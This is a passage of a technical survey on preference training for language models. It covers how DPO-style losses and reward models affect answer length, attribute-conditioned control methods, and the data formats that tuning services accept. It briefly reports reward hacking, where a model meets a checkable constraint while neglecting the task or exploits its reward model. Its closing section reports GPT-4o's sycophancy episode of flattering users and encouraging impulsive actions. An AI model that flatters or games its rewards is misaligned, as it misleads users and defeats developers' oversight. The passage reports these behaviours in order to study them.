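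The version with the sum differs from DPO because SimPO has no reference model. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which is also lower for longer responses, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this partly offsets the effect of length. SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four training set-ups, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval.

*Triple Preference Optimization* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) disputes SimPO's explanation. Its method, TPO, sums log-probabilities and has no reference model, yet its answers on Arena-Hard were among the three shortest of the methods compared in every setting. In a variant that averages log-probabilities, requiring a larger gap between preferred and rejected responses made answers longer. Whether a method sums or averages therefore does not by itself determine how long its answers are.

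TPO also trains the model to imitate a third, "gold" response to each prompt, which may keep its answers at a normal length. But imitation alone doesn't seem to be enough. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) imitates the preferred response and sums log-probabilities, and Meng and colleagues found that its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's. Averaging log-probabilities instead of summing them also shortened TPO's answers in most settings. Summing probably contributes to long answers in some methods, but its effect depends on the rest of the loss.

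DPO can shorten answers, so its loss does not always favour length. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of its own responses, the average length on AlpacaEval fell from 1,899 to 1,837 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3%. DPO on HelpSteer2-Preference also shortened answers. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO lengthened answers less than PPO did on all three of their datasets, although PPO's reward does not sum log-probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity, but only when preferred responses are systematically longer.

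### Training data that favour short answers

Two experiments from 2026 produced answers that were too short. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to teach a model new facts. The preferred answers followed a short template, while the rejected ones were long and free-form. The model's answers were about 15 words long after ordinary DPO and only two words after KTO, so a pointwise loss can shift length at least as much as a pairwise one.

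The researchers' own method, which tries to ignore differences in style, had the opposite problem and made answers too long. Its answers averaged 200 words at the best point in training and 382 at the end, when some repeated the same sentence until they reached the length limit.

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model's writing sound less artificial. The AI judge that labelled the data preferred the shorter response in 68% of pairs. After DPO on 240 pairs, the median answer was 75 characters long, although the prompt specified about 300.

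These results are consistent with the idea that training exaggerates whatever length preference the data contain. They are evidence against the claims that the loss always lengthens answers and that AI judges always prefer longer ones.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Reward models no longer all favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2, on school maths problems. For each problem, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. A reward model without length bias should score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often.

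All five models showed a significant bias, but the direction varied. An older model based on DeBERTa could not reliably distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was long. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and evidently overcorrected.

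Some recent models still favour longer answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that standard reward models' scores correlate with length on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test in which style can conflict with quality. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO training on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements from 227 people, lengthened the answers of models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. A developer therefore has to measure the length bias of a particular dataset and reward model rather than assume its direction.

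### What length penalties and balanced data achieve

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward. In the DPO loss, this adds a term for the difference in length:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|\big)$$

Suppose α is 0.01 and the two implicit rewards are equal. Ordinary DPO would push them apart with a strength of 0.5. The penalty reduces this to 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and raises it to 0.73 if the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter. The model therefore learns more from pairs whose preferred response is the shorter one.

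The length penalty brought answers close to their original length without a significant change in win rate, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers. Raising beta can also shorten DPO's answers, but it limits every other improvement too. At the same average length, models with a small beta and a length penalty had win rates almost 20% higher on dialogues, and almost 15% higher on summaries, than models with a large beta and no penalty.

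Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the dialogue answers in the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate then stopped improving. With the penalty, the win rate kept rising through two epochs and ended higher.

Balancing preference data by length has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. After balancing on Stack Exchange, PPO produced answers that averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

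In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, balancing the whole dataset did not stop answers from collapsing to 75 characters. Using only pairs whose responses differed in length by 30 characters or less also left answers too short, because the conversational style the researchers wanted tends to be brief. Similarly, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards others.

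Even a successful repair only changes the model's usual length. Suppose the concise bread answer has 20 tokens and the detailed one has 220, and the reference model writes each half the time. If 70% of judgements favour the detailed answer, its reward is higher by 0.85. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty changes the optimal model as follows:

| Penalty per token (α) | Detailed answers | Concise answers |
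|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 0.02% |
| 0.004 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.00425 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.005 | 18% | 82% |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

A developer can choose any row, but everyone who asks the question in the same words gets the same mixture, because the penalty gives the model no information about which answer a user wants.

### Too long by default or unable to be brief

A user can often specify the desired length by adding "one sentence, please". A model whose responses are too long by default may still follow this request well, since the reference model could already do so.

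Training could still destroy this ability if the reward did not depend on the request. Suppose the reference model gives the concise answer 99.9% of the time when a user asks for one sentence, but the reward for the detailed answer is still 0.85 higher. With a beta of 0.1, the optimal model would multiply the odds of the detailed answer by about 4,900, and only 17% of answers would be concise. If the reference model had followed the request 99.999% of the time, 95% would be concise. A length penalty applies equally to every prompt, so the data still have to include such requests.

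The collapse to 75 characters comes closest to this kind of failure in these experiments, because the model wrote far less than the prompt asked for. Researchers could test directly for the opposite problem by giving the model the same questions with and without a request for a one-sentence answer, before and after preference training, and checking whether the short answers were still correct.

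## Experiments that train on several labelled attributes

A model can learn to write answers of different lengths for different users if its training prompts specify the length, even if most of the examples are detailed answers.

### How a label keeps rare answers useful

Suppose a dataset has 950 detailed answers and 50 concise ones to questions like the one about bread. A model that learns to imitate all of them will be concise 5% of the time. Now suppose each training prompt also states the verbosity of its answer, 4 for the detailed ones and 1 for the concise ones. With this label *a* in the input, the loss is −log π_θ(y|x,a), and it is lowest when

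$$\pi(y\mid x,a)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,y)}{p(a\mid x)}$$

where *p* is a frequency in the data. No detailed answer has a verbosity of 1, so a model asked for that level should always be concise. The 950 detailed answers have no influence on this setting. In comparisons with a 70–30 split, by contrast, each vote for detail counts against the concise answer.

Rare settings are still harder to learn, and they are sensitive to labelling errors. If raters mislabel 5% of each kind of answer, about 47 detailed answers and about 47 concise ones will be labelled with a verbosity of 1. The model would then write a detailed answer half the time when a user asks for a short one.

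The input can instead contain a weight for each attribute's importance. Suppose the detailed answer is rated 4 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity, and the concise answer is rated 3 and 1. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on verbosity, the detailed answer wins by 4 to 3. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the concise answer wins by 1.8 to 0.8. The same ratings therefore produce a different training target for each set of weights.

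### Imitating responses with attribute labels

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, trained a model on seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9. They first trained a network to predict the ratings that people had given to responses in the OpenAssistant dataset. They then used this network to label about 400,000 conversations, most of which had no human attribute ratings, and trained a language model to produce each response from its prompt and labels. Finally, they asked the model for responses of the highest quality and used the prediction network to rate the results. They trained the model again with those ratings in the input, so a poor response to a request for top quality became an example of poor quality.

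One comparison isolates the effect of the labels. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions, and a model trained to imitate all of OpenAssistant without labels got 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's total. Adding human attribute ratings to the input raised this to 96.2%. The ratings let the model learn from both good and bad responses and then be asked for the best, instead of imitating them all alike. After a round of training on the best responses, replacing the human ratings with predicted ones raised the score from 98.1% to 102.7%, possibly because one network's ratings are more consistent than those of many annotators.

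The finished model scored 104.2%, but its answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers. Human judges also ranked it above ChatGPT, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

There is less evidence that users could control the attributes. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, a classifier's average toxicity score rose from 0.063 at the lowest toxicity setting to 0.104 at the highest. The researchers tested humour on only two prompts. When asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, the model replied that it didn't know any.

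In *HelpSteer*, NVIDIA added verbosity, which was not among the seven attributes. NVIDIA trained a prediction network on both datasets and used it to add the new labels to OpenAssistant's responses, so annotators did not have to rate the verbosity of every training example.

A model may not follow the labels in its input. Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that the original SteerLM method never checks whether responses have the requested attributes. Their revision, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses from the original model and trains towards the distribution in the formula above, using a reward model to estimate p(a|x,y). The original loss also has no penalty for moving away from a reference model. In dialogue experiments, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that its own version of SteerLM moved far from the fine-tuned starting model, while DPO stayed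 close.

Researchers still use the approach as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which builds control into pretraining, compares its method with a SteerLM-style model trained on 361,018 conversations with attributes and their levels in the prompt.

### Helpfulness and verbosity on Mistral-7B

*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests the bread problem most directly. Its method, directional preference alignment (DPA), puts one weight for helpfulness and one for verbosity in the prompt. The squares of the two weights add up to one, so each pair is a direction in a plane.

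The researchers fitted a reward model by regression to the ratings in HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Only HelpSteer has verbosity ratings, but the trained reward model could estimate verbosity for any response. They then trained the language model in four rounds. In most rounds, the current model wrote 16 responses for each combination of prompt and direction, with five directions per prompt. The researchers kept the response that the reward model scored highest for each direction, and trained a new copy of the starting model to imitate the chosen responses with the direction included in the prompt.

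The directions were spread evenly from 0 degrees, which is pure helpfulness, to 45 degrees, which gives helpfulness and verbosity equal and opposite weights. In the example with ratings of 4 and 4 against 3 and 1, the detailed answer scores higher up to about 18 degrees, and the concise one scores higher beyond that. The concise answer would therefore be the training target for 59% of directions, even though it has the lower helpfulness rating.

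On 2,000 held-out prompts, DPA achieved higher helpfulness than both SteerLM and a DPO model with the same starting point, at any level of verbosity those models reached. However, the reward model that scored the responses had also selected DPA's training responses, which gave DPA an advantage. On AlpacaEval, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the judge's preferences differ from the reward model's.

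DPA shows that one model can vary its verbosity on request without a large loss in overall win rate. It is unclear whether ratings made this possible, because DPA differed from the DPO baseline in its labels, its loss, its use of newly written responses and the weights in its prompt, any of which could have contributed.

A request for exact attribute levels may be impossible to satisfy. A SteerLM user can ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and minimum verbosity, but there may be no such summary, and the model's behaviour is then unpredictable. Weighting the attributes avoids this problem because some response is always the best available. But the user then can't ask for a particular length, and the same weights may produce two sentences for one question and two paragraphs for another.

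### Rare combinations and correlated attributes

Labelling more attributes leaves fewer examples of each combination of levels. SteerLM's seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, far more than its 400,000 conversations. HelpSteer's five attributes with five levels each allow 3,125, so its 37,000 responses average about 12 per combination. Some combinations have fewer because attributes are correlated. If long answers are usually the helpful ones, the data will have few examples of the short, helpful answers that a user in a hurry wants.

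In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to fill such gaps with new responses. They added each response's reward-model scores, rounded to one decimal place, to its prompt and trained Llama 2 7B to imitate the responses. Most responses in the data had middling scores, and few scored highly on two rewards at once. The researchers therefore generated 20,000 more by asking the trained model for the maximum score on every reward except one, and a random score on that one. They scored these responses, discarded any that fell below a threshold on every reward, and trained on the rest with their actual scores in the prompt. This improved the trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness and between two qualities of summaries.

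Results also depend on which scores the user requests. For a user who cares 80% about one reward and 20% about another, Yang and colleagues got better results by requesting the maximum for the first and a score 40% of the way up the range for the second than by requesting scores 80% and 20% of the way up. Requesting less than the maximum on the more important reward apparently wastes quality that the model could provide.

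Training on scores was much cheaper than reinforcement learning. For two rewards and five settings, the computing costs were:

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, separately for each setting | 5 | 1,477 |
| PPO for each reward, then averaging the models' weights | 2 | 623 |
| Yang and colleagues, existing responses only | 1 | 54 |
| Yang and colleagues, with two rounds of new responses | 1 | 153 |

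The method that used less compute also gave the best trade-offs, but the same reward models supplied the training scores and scored the results. None of the experiments had a reward for length.

The summarisation results suggest that training on a single preference can remove an ability. The original Llama 2 model wrote faithful summaries that people did not much like. Fine-tuning it on preferred summaries made its summaries more popular but less faithful, and training it further with PPO recovered little of the lost faithfulness. The model with scores in its prompt started from the original Llama 2 and could still write faithful summaries when asked for them.

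### When objectives conflict

Weighted sums tend to favour extreme answers. Suppose the detailed answer about bread has a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 4, the concise one has 3 and 1, and a medium-length one has 3.3 and 2.5. No pair of weights gives the medium-length answer the highest score. As a user lowers the weight on verbosity, the target jumps from the detailed answer to the concise one.

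He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, address this with a method called multi-objective control (MOC). Their model receives a vector *p* in its prompt with one entry for each reward, and the entries add up to one. PPO then maximises

$$c_1\sum_k p_k J_k\;-\;c_2\max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],\,p)-\phi\big)$$

where J_k is the usual PPO objective for reward *k*, E[R] is the vector of average rewards, MSE is the mean squared difference and φ is a tolerance. The vector therefore serves both as a set of weights and as a target. With entries of 0.8 and 0.2, the second term pulls the average rewards towards 0.8 and 0.2. This makes settings in the middle reachable, but it can also push a reward down once it exceeds its target, even if the improvement costs nothing elsewhere. The rewards also have to be on a scale that makes such targets sensible.

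Improving one part of the objective can make the other worse. Suppose one part improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the other in the direction (−2, 1). Averaging the two gives (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the first part worse. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give (0.1, 0.3), which improves both. To find such weights at each step, MOC minimises the length of the weighted average of the two gradients. If the minimum length is zero, no small step improves both parts. Calculating the minimum exactly takes too much computation for a language model, so the researchers minimise an upper bound based on PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each response was. The guarantee of improving both parts applies to the exact calculation.

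In a simple game where an agent can fish or gather wood, PPO with a weighted sum of the two rewards mostly pursued one activity, whatever the weights. A single MOC model followed the requested balance closely. For language models, He and colleagues report that MOC offered better control and better trade-offs than earlier methods, including the method of Yang and colleagues. It also worked for preference vectors absent from training, so users aren't limited to the settings the developers chose. Training takes about as much compute as ordinary RLHF with one reward, and a 7-billion-parameter model can be trained on a single GPU.

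### Adding a condition to DPO

SteerLM, DPA, the score-based method and MOC all rate single responses, but the derivation of DPO suggests that paired comparisons can also train this kind of control. If a condition *c* is part of the prompt, both responses in a pair share it, so the normalising term still cancels. The data only have to include pairs whose winner depends on *c*.

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, made such pairs from ratings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. (Their method is also abbreviated CPO but is unrelated to contrastive preference optimisation.) A response scores better the closer its ratings are to the levels requested in the prompt, and for attributes with no requested level, higher ratings score better. If verbosity were one of the attributes, the concise bread answer would win when the prompt requested level 1, and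 the detailed one would win when it requested level 4. The model first learns to imitate responses to prompts that include the requested levels, then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B in this way, and GPT-4 scored its answers from 1 to 10 on a separate test for each attribute:

| Model and request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
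| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The model scored highest on each attribute when asked for that attribute, so DPO can train a model to follow such requests. The paper's headline average of 7.69 combines the best row for each test, and achieving it in practice would require knowing in advance which attribute each prompt calls for. With the same request for every prompt, the model did about as well on average as one trained with ordinary DPO. Asking for maximum harmlessness made it much less helpful.

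*Combining pairs with other rewards.* Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, had earlier extended DPO to several objectives without putting a condition in the prompt. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), needs pairs for only one objective, *k*. The other objectives can come from any reward models, including ones fitted to ratings. With weights *w* on the objectives, the loss is

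$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the detailed bread answer, but its brevity reward is 3 points lower than the concise answer's. If only the annotators' preferences count, the detailed answer's implicit reward should be 0.85 higher than the concise answer's. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, it should be 1.08 lower, so training favours the concise answer. The length penalty for DPO is a special case in which the extra reward falls with each token.

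Zhou and colleagues show that even the one set of comparisons is optional, because a developer can label the pairs at random. Random labels favor neither response on average, so the loss is lowest when the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards equals the difference between their scores from the reward models. The training still requires two responses to each prompt.

In tests that balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, MODPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on simulated labels, and better than DPO on a weighted mixture of the two datasets. It took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. But each weighting needs its own model, so a user who wants a short answer has to switch models. Some attributes were also correlated, because copying passages from the source text made answers both more factual and more complete. One test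 of three objectives therefore used overall preference instead of completeness.

### Length limits with ordinary DPO

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested whether a model can learn to be brief on request from ordinary pairs, which would mean it does not need ratings of single responses. The method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), used 3,200 pairs of human-ranked responses from OpenAssistant. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at least ten words, the preferred response was longer in 1,894 and shorter in 1,083.

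The researchers made two copies of each remaining pair and added a sentence to each prompt setting a word limit. In one copy, both responses met the limit and the original winner stayed the winner. In the other, the limit fell between the two lengths, so only the shorter response met it and became the winner. This rule reverses the preference in one copy of each of the 1,894 pairs with a longer winner. The paper gives the number of reversals as 1,083, but that is its count of pairs with a shorter winner. The copies with a loose limit teach the model that a longer answer is still better when it fits. Without them, the model could learn to answer as briefly as possible whenever a prompt mentions a limit.

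The researchers then trained with the ordinary DPO loss on the original pairs and the 5,954 new ones. For the test, they added length limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large had given to the prompt without a limit. An answer over the limit lost automatically. GPT-4 compared each of the other answers with that shortest answer.

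| Starting model | Training | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 135 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 140 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 202 |
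| Llama 3 8B, base | LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 153 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 143 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 161 |

LIFT helped the base models most, cutting the share of answers over the limit by about nine tenths. The length penalty, which is applied regardless of the request, helped much less. When the researchers reduced every limit to a tenth of its original length, the Llama 2 base model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded nearly all of them, and results with the length penalty followed a similar trend. LIFT's failure rate stayed below 10%, although most limits in its training data were between 50 and 300 words and nearly all of the reduced ones were under 50.

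The LIFT models had higher win rates mostly because they obeyed the length limits more often. Among answers that met the limit, the Llama 2 base model won about 13% of comparisons after DPO and 15% after LIFT, and the Llama 3 base model won about 12% after either. These groups are not strictly comparable, since the DPO models may have met the limit mainly on easier prompts. But there is no evidence in these figures that LIFT made answers worse to keep them short.

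This is strong evidence that concise answers were hard to obtain because the input didn't specify a length limit, not because the data were pairwise, since all of the models trained on pairs with a pairwise loss. LIFT also used each response's word count, but a program can count words, so the method needed no new human labels. For qualities that a program can't measure, such as tact, a developer would need more labels, which could be ratings or comparisons on that quality. LIFT also trained on almost three times as many pairs as ordinary DPO, so the experiment would be cleaner with a control that added length limits without reversing any winners.

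LIFT had little effect on answers to prompts without a word limit. The Llama 2 base model's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate was 9.9% with LIFT and 8.6% with DPO. The Llama 3 instruct model's ordinary win rate fell from 25.8% to 22.7%, but its length-controlled win rate hardly changed. The length-controlled measure has a weakness, though, because changing only the word limits in the prompts moved this model's score between 23% and 29%, a wider range than many of the differences between training methods.

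Training on one preference with ordinary DPO did not make either model noticeably worse at following length limits, even though the preferred response was usually the longer one. The Llama 2 chat model broke 28.2% of the length limits before this training and 15.1% after it. For the Llama 3 instruct model, the figures were 7.0% and 7.1%. Both were already chat models, and 3,200 pairs is a small dataset, so longer training on data with a stronger preference for detail could do more harm.

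Among released models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49% of its answers and Llama 3 70B in 10%. GPT-4 Turbo often ignored the limit, but because a single extra word counted as a failure, its result doesn't show that it couldn't write a short answer. The test also used one fixed wording and set only maximum lengths, while real users are more likely to ask for "a quick answer" than for 83 words or fewer.

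## Data formats used in released models and products

Developers of released models rarely rely on one format. Recent recipes use comparisons for open-ended conversation and automatic checks of single responses for mathematics, code and explicit instructions. Their reports are good evidence of what developers chose and had the resources to do, but not of which format would have given the better model, because developers usually change the data, the judges and the algorithm together in a new release.

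### Open recipes from 2025 and 2026

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. For ordinary conversation, Reflection's annotators rate individual responses on a five-point scale for nine attributes, including coverage, clarity, tone and focus, and also compare responses in pairs. Reflection uses these labels to calibrate a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates other models' responses, rather than to train Beam directly. The reward model then evaluates the new responses Beam writes during reinforcement learning.

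Reflection keeps collecting new labels because how much people value each attribute changes over time. Beam may also learn to exploit the reward model, and only human labels on its latest responses can reveal this.

Many of Beam's other rewards are pointwise. On factual questions, a correct answer receives 1, declining to answer receives 0.5 and a wrong answer receives 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model has a better than even chance of being right. A separate reward covers requests for a particular length. Reflection also adds constraints on length, format or vocabulary to real users' requests. A Python function checks the constraint, and a judge model checks that the response addresses the request. A response receives the reward only if it passes both checks, because a model trained with the function alone learns to meet the constraint and neglect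 the task.

This resembles length-instruction fine-tuning because the prompt states the desired length, but each response is labeled pass or fail instead of being compared with another. Beam's scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose by 24.7% during reinforcement learning. That gain covers many kinds of instruction, so it doesn't measure how much Beam improved at being brief.

Reflection trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user left out necessary information, which led Beam to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. To stop this, Reflection lowered the preference reward for responses that included unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and for responses that withheld content, such as by asking for clarification instead of answering. Penalising only unnecessary content might have favoured answers that were short because they left something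 out.

Reflection also estimated how quickly reinforcement learning changes a habit:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the share of responses that show the habit, L is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), *g* is the habit's advantage in reward, and κη is a constant fitted to one earlier run. For the same advantage, L changes about 25 times as fast for a habit found in half the responses as for one found in 1%. Reflection used the formula to predict misbehaviour, not length. If it also holds for length, a model that rarely writes concise answers would be slow to learn to write them, even when the reward favours them.

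*Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, describes DPO on pairs that handles length by averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. SimPO also averages over tokens, but this method keeps the reference model. Its beta of 5 is equivalent to a beta of 0.05 in ordinary DPO when both responses have 100 tokens, and 0.01 when both have 500.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that sends each response to a suitable checker or reward model. In competitive programming, a program receives a reward of 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. In reasoning training, a judge model checks answers to mathematics and science questions. NVIDIA also trains several specialised teacher models, then trains Nemotron 3.5 Super to imitate their token probabilities on its own responses.

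The teacher for conversation learns from comparisons with a fixed response that another open model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote to the same prompt. Suppose the teacher writes 16 answers to the bread question. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, while comparing each answer with the fixed response takes 16. Each answer gets a score relative to the same baseline, so the reward is a number for each response even though it comes from comparisons. But a weak fixed response may lose to all 16 answers, which would not help much in finding the best one. NVIDIA averages scores on several criteria instead of using one overall score, which may preserve more of the differences between answers.

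In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a reward model compared pairs of responses from the model being trained. It gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and each pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. To save computation, NVIDIA compared only enough pairs to connect all the responses, directly or indirectly. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it returned to comparing every pair to get a better training signal.

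The reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano scored only the final answer, but responses still quickly grew longer during training, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. NVIDIA therefore gave a bonus to responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt and a matching penalty to longer ones. Nemotron-Cascade 2 kept this adjustment, along with a bonus for concise responses that were good enough.

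The teacher for video questions in Nemotron 3.5 uses a simpler rule, under which a correct response keeps its full reward if its reasoning has at most 1,024 tokens. The reward then falls gradually to 95% at 4,096 tokens and stays there, so a long correct response always earns more than a short wrong one. But when NVIDIA prepared the supervised fine-tuning data, it removed reasoning examples shorter than 5,000 tokens. Because a single recipe can encourage longer reasoning at one stage and shorter reasoning at another, we can infer little about the format of the released model's preference data from the length of its responses.

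In *Olmo 3* (2025), the research institute Ai2 used three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program or judge can verify. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO stage had 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, nobody judged either response. Ai2 assumed that the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters was better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion, which keeps the cost of producing pairs low. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 came from longer conversations.

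Ai2 found a length bias in the unfiltered pairs. The two responses differed by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and by more than 564 in a fifth of the pairs from large and small models. Controlling for length made responses much shorter and lowered benchmark scores after DPO, but the model performed better after reinforcement learning.

DPO has a longer record in released models. Lambert lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron-4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Lambert expects the growth of reasoning models to shift preference training back to reinforcement learning, since their developers already need the infrastructure for it. NVIDIA's move from DPO in Nemotron-4 to reinforcement learning in its recent models fits this prediction, but it changed the method more than the data format, because the newer models still learn conversation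 from comparisons.

### What tuning services and software accept

Companies that let customers tune their models usually ask for pairs of responses. A record for OpenAI's DPO service contains a prompt, a preferred response and a non-preferred one. Microsoft allows exactly two responses per prompt, and AWS requires preferred and non-preferred candidates for its Nova models. Together AI recommends its DPO service to customers with ranked responses to the same prompt.

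Only some user logs contain paired preference data, although Microsoft suggests that customers often already have preference data from logs and A/B tests. A log contains pairs if, for example, users regenerated an answer or chose between two. An ordinary A/B test shows each user one version of a product and compares average results, so it yields no pairs of responses to the same prompt.

OpenAI has a separate service for scores on single responses. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a customer-defined grader that scores every response the model writes during training. A log of old ratings doesn't fit either service directly, because one needs pairs and the other needs a grader that can score new responses.

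OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. The closure covers both services, so it doesn't show that OpenAI considers one format better.

An example in OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) shows how easily preference pairs can mix length with another quality. To teach a customer-support model a friendly tone, the guide generates 500 pairs, using one prompt for enthusiastic replies and another for terse replies without empathy. In the sample pair, both replies ask for the customer's order number, but the preferred one has 48 words and the rejected one seven. The data therefore can't distinguish a preference for warmth from a preference for length. Adding pairs in which the preferred reply is short and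 friendly and the rejected one is long and cold would separate the two.

Open software gives developers more choice. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* describes the data that TRL, a widely used training library, accepts:

| Training tool in TRL | Preference data it accepts |
|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs |
| Reward model | Pairs |
| KTO and BCO | Single responses labelled true or false, or pairs |
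| Process reward model | Solutions with each step labelled true or false |

The standard tool for training reward models accepts only pairs, although the method can also use ratings. A developer who wants to use ratings has to write some code or use other software.

Hugging Face's TRL library can split pairs into single responses but has no tool for combining single responses into pairs. Hugging Face warns that the responses in a pair may both be good or both be bad, and advises checking their absolute quality before splitting them. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the KTO tool splits pairs automatically and labels every rejected response false, so the developer has to check quality beforehand.

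A developer with records of both thumbs up and thumbs down can train with KTO or BCO. When the labels are unbalanced, Hugging Face recommends weighting the examples in KTO so that the total weight of the good ones is between 1 and 4/3 times that of the bad ones. With 9,000 thumbs up, each with a weight of 1, and 1,000 thumbs down, each thumbs down would need a weight between 6.75 and 9.

If a developer has only thumbs-up ratings, the simplest option is to fine-tune the model to imitate the approved responses. Hugging Face reports that some users have trained successfully with KTO on good examples alone. Neither approach teaches the model what to avoid. To use DPO, the developer would need a second response to each prompt and a judgement of which is better. The developer can't safely assume that the new response is worse just because nobody has approved it.

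### Thumbs up and sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

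OpenAI's follow-up post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

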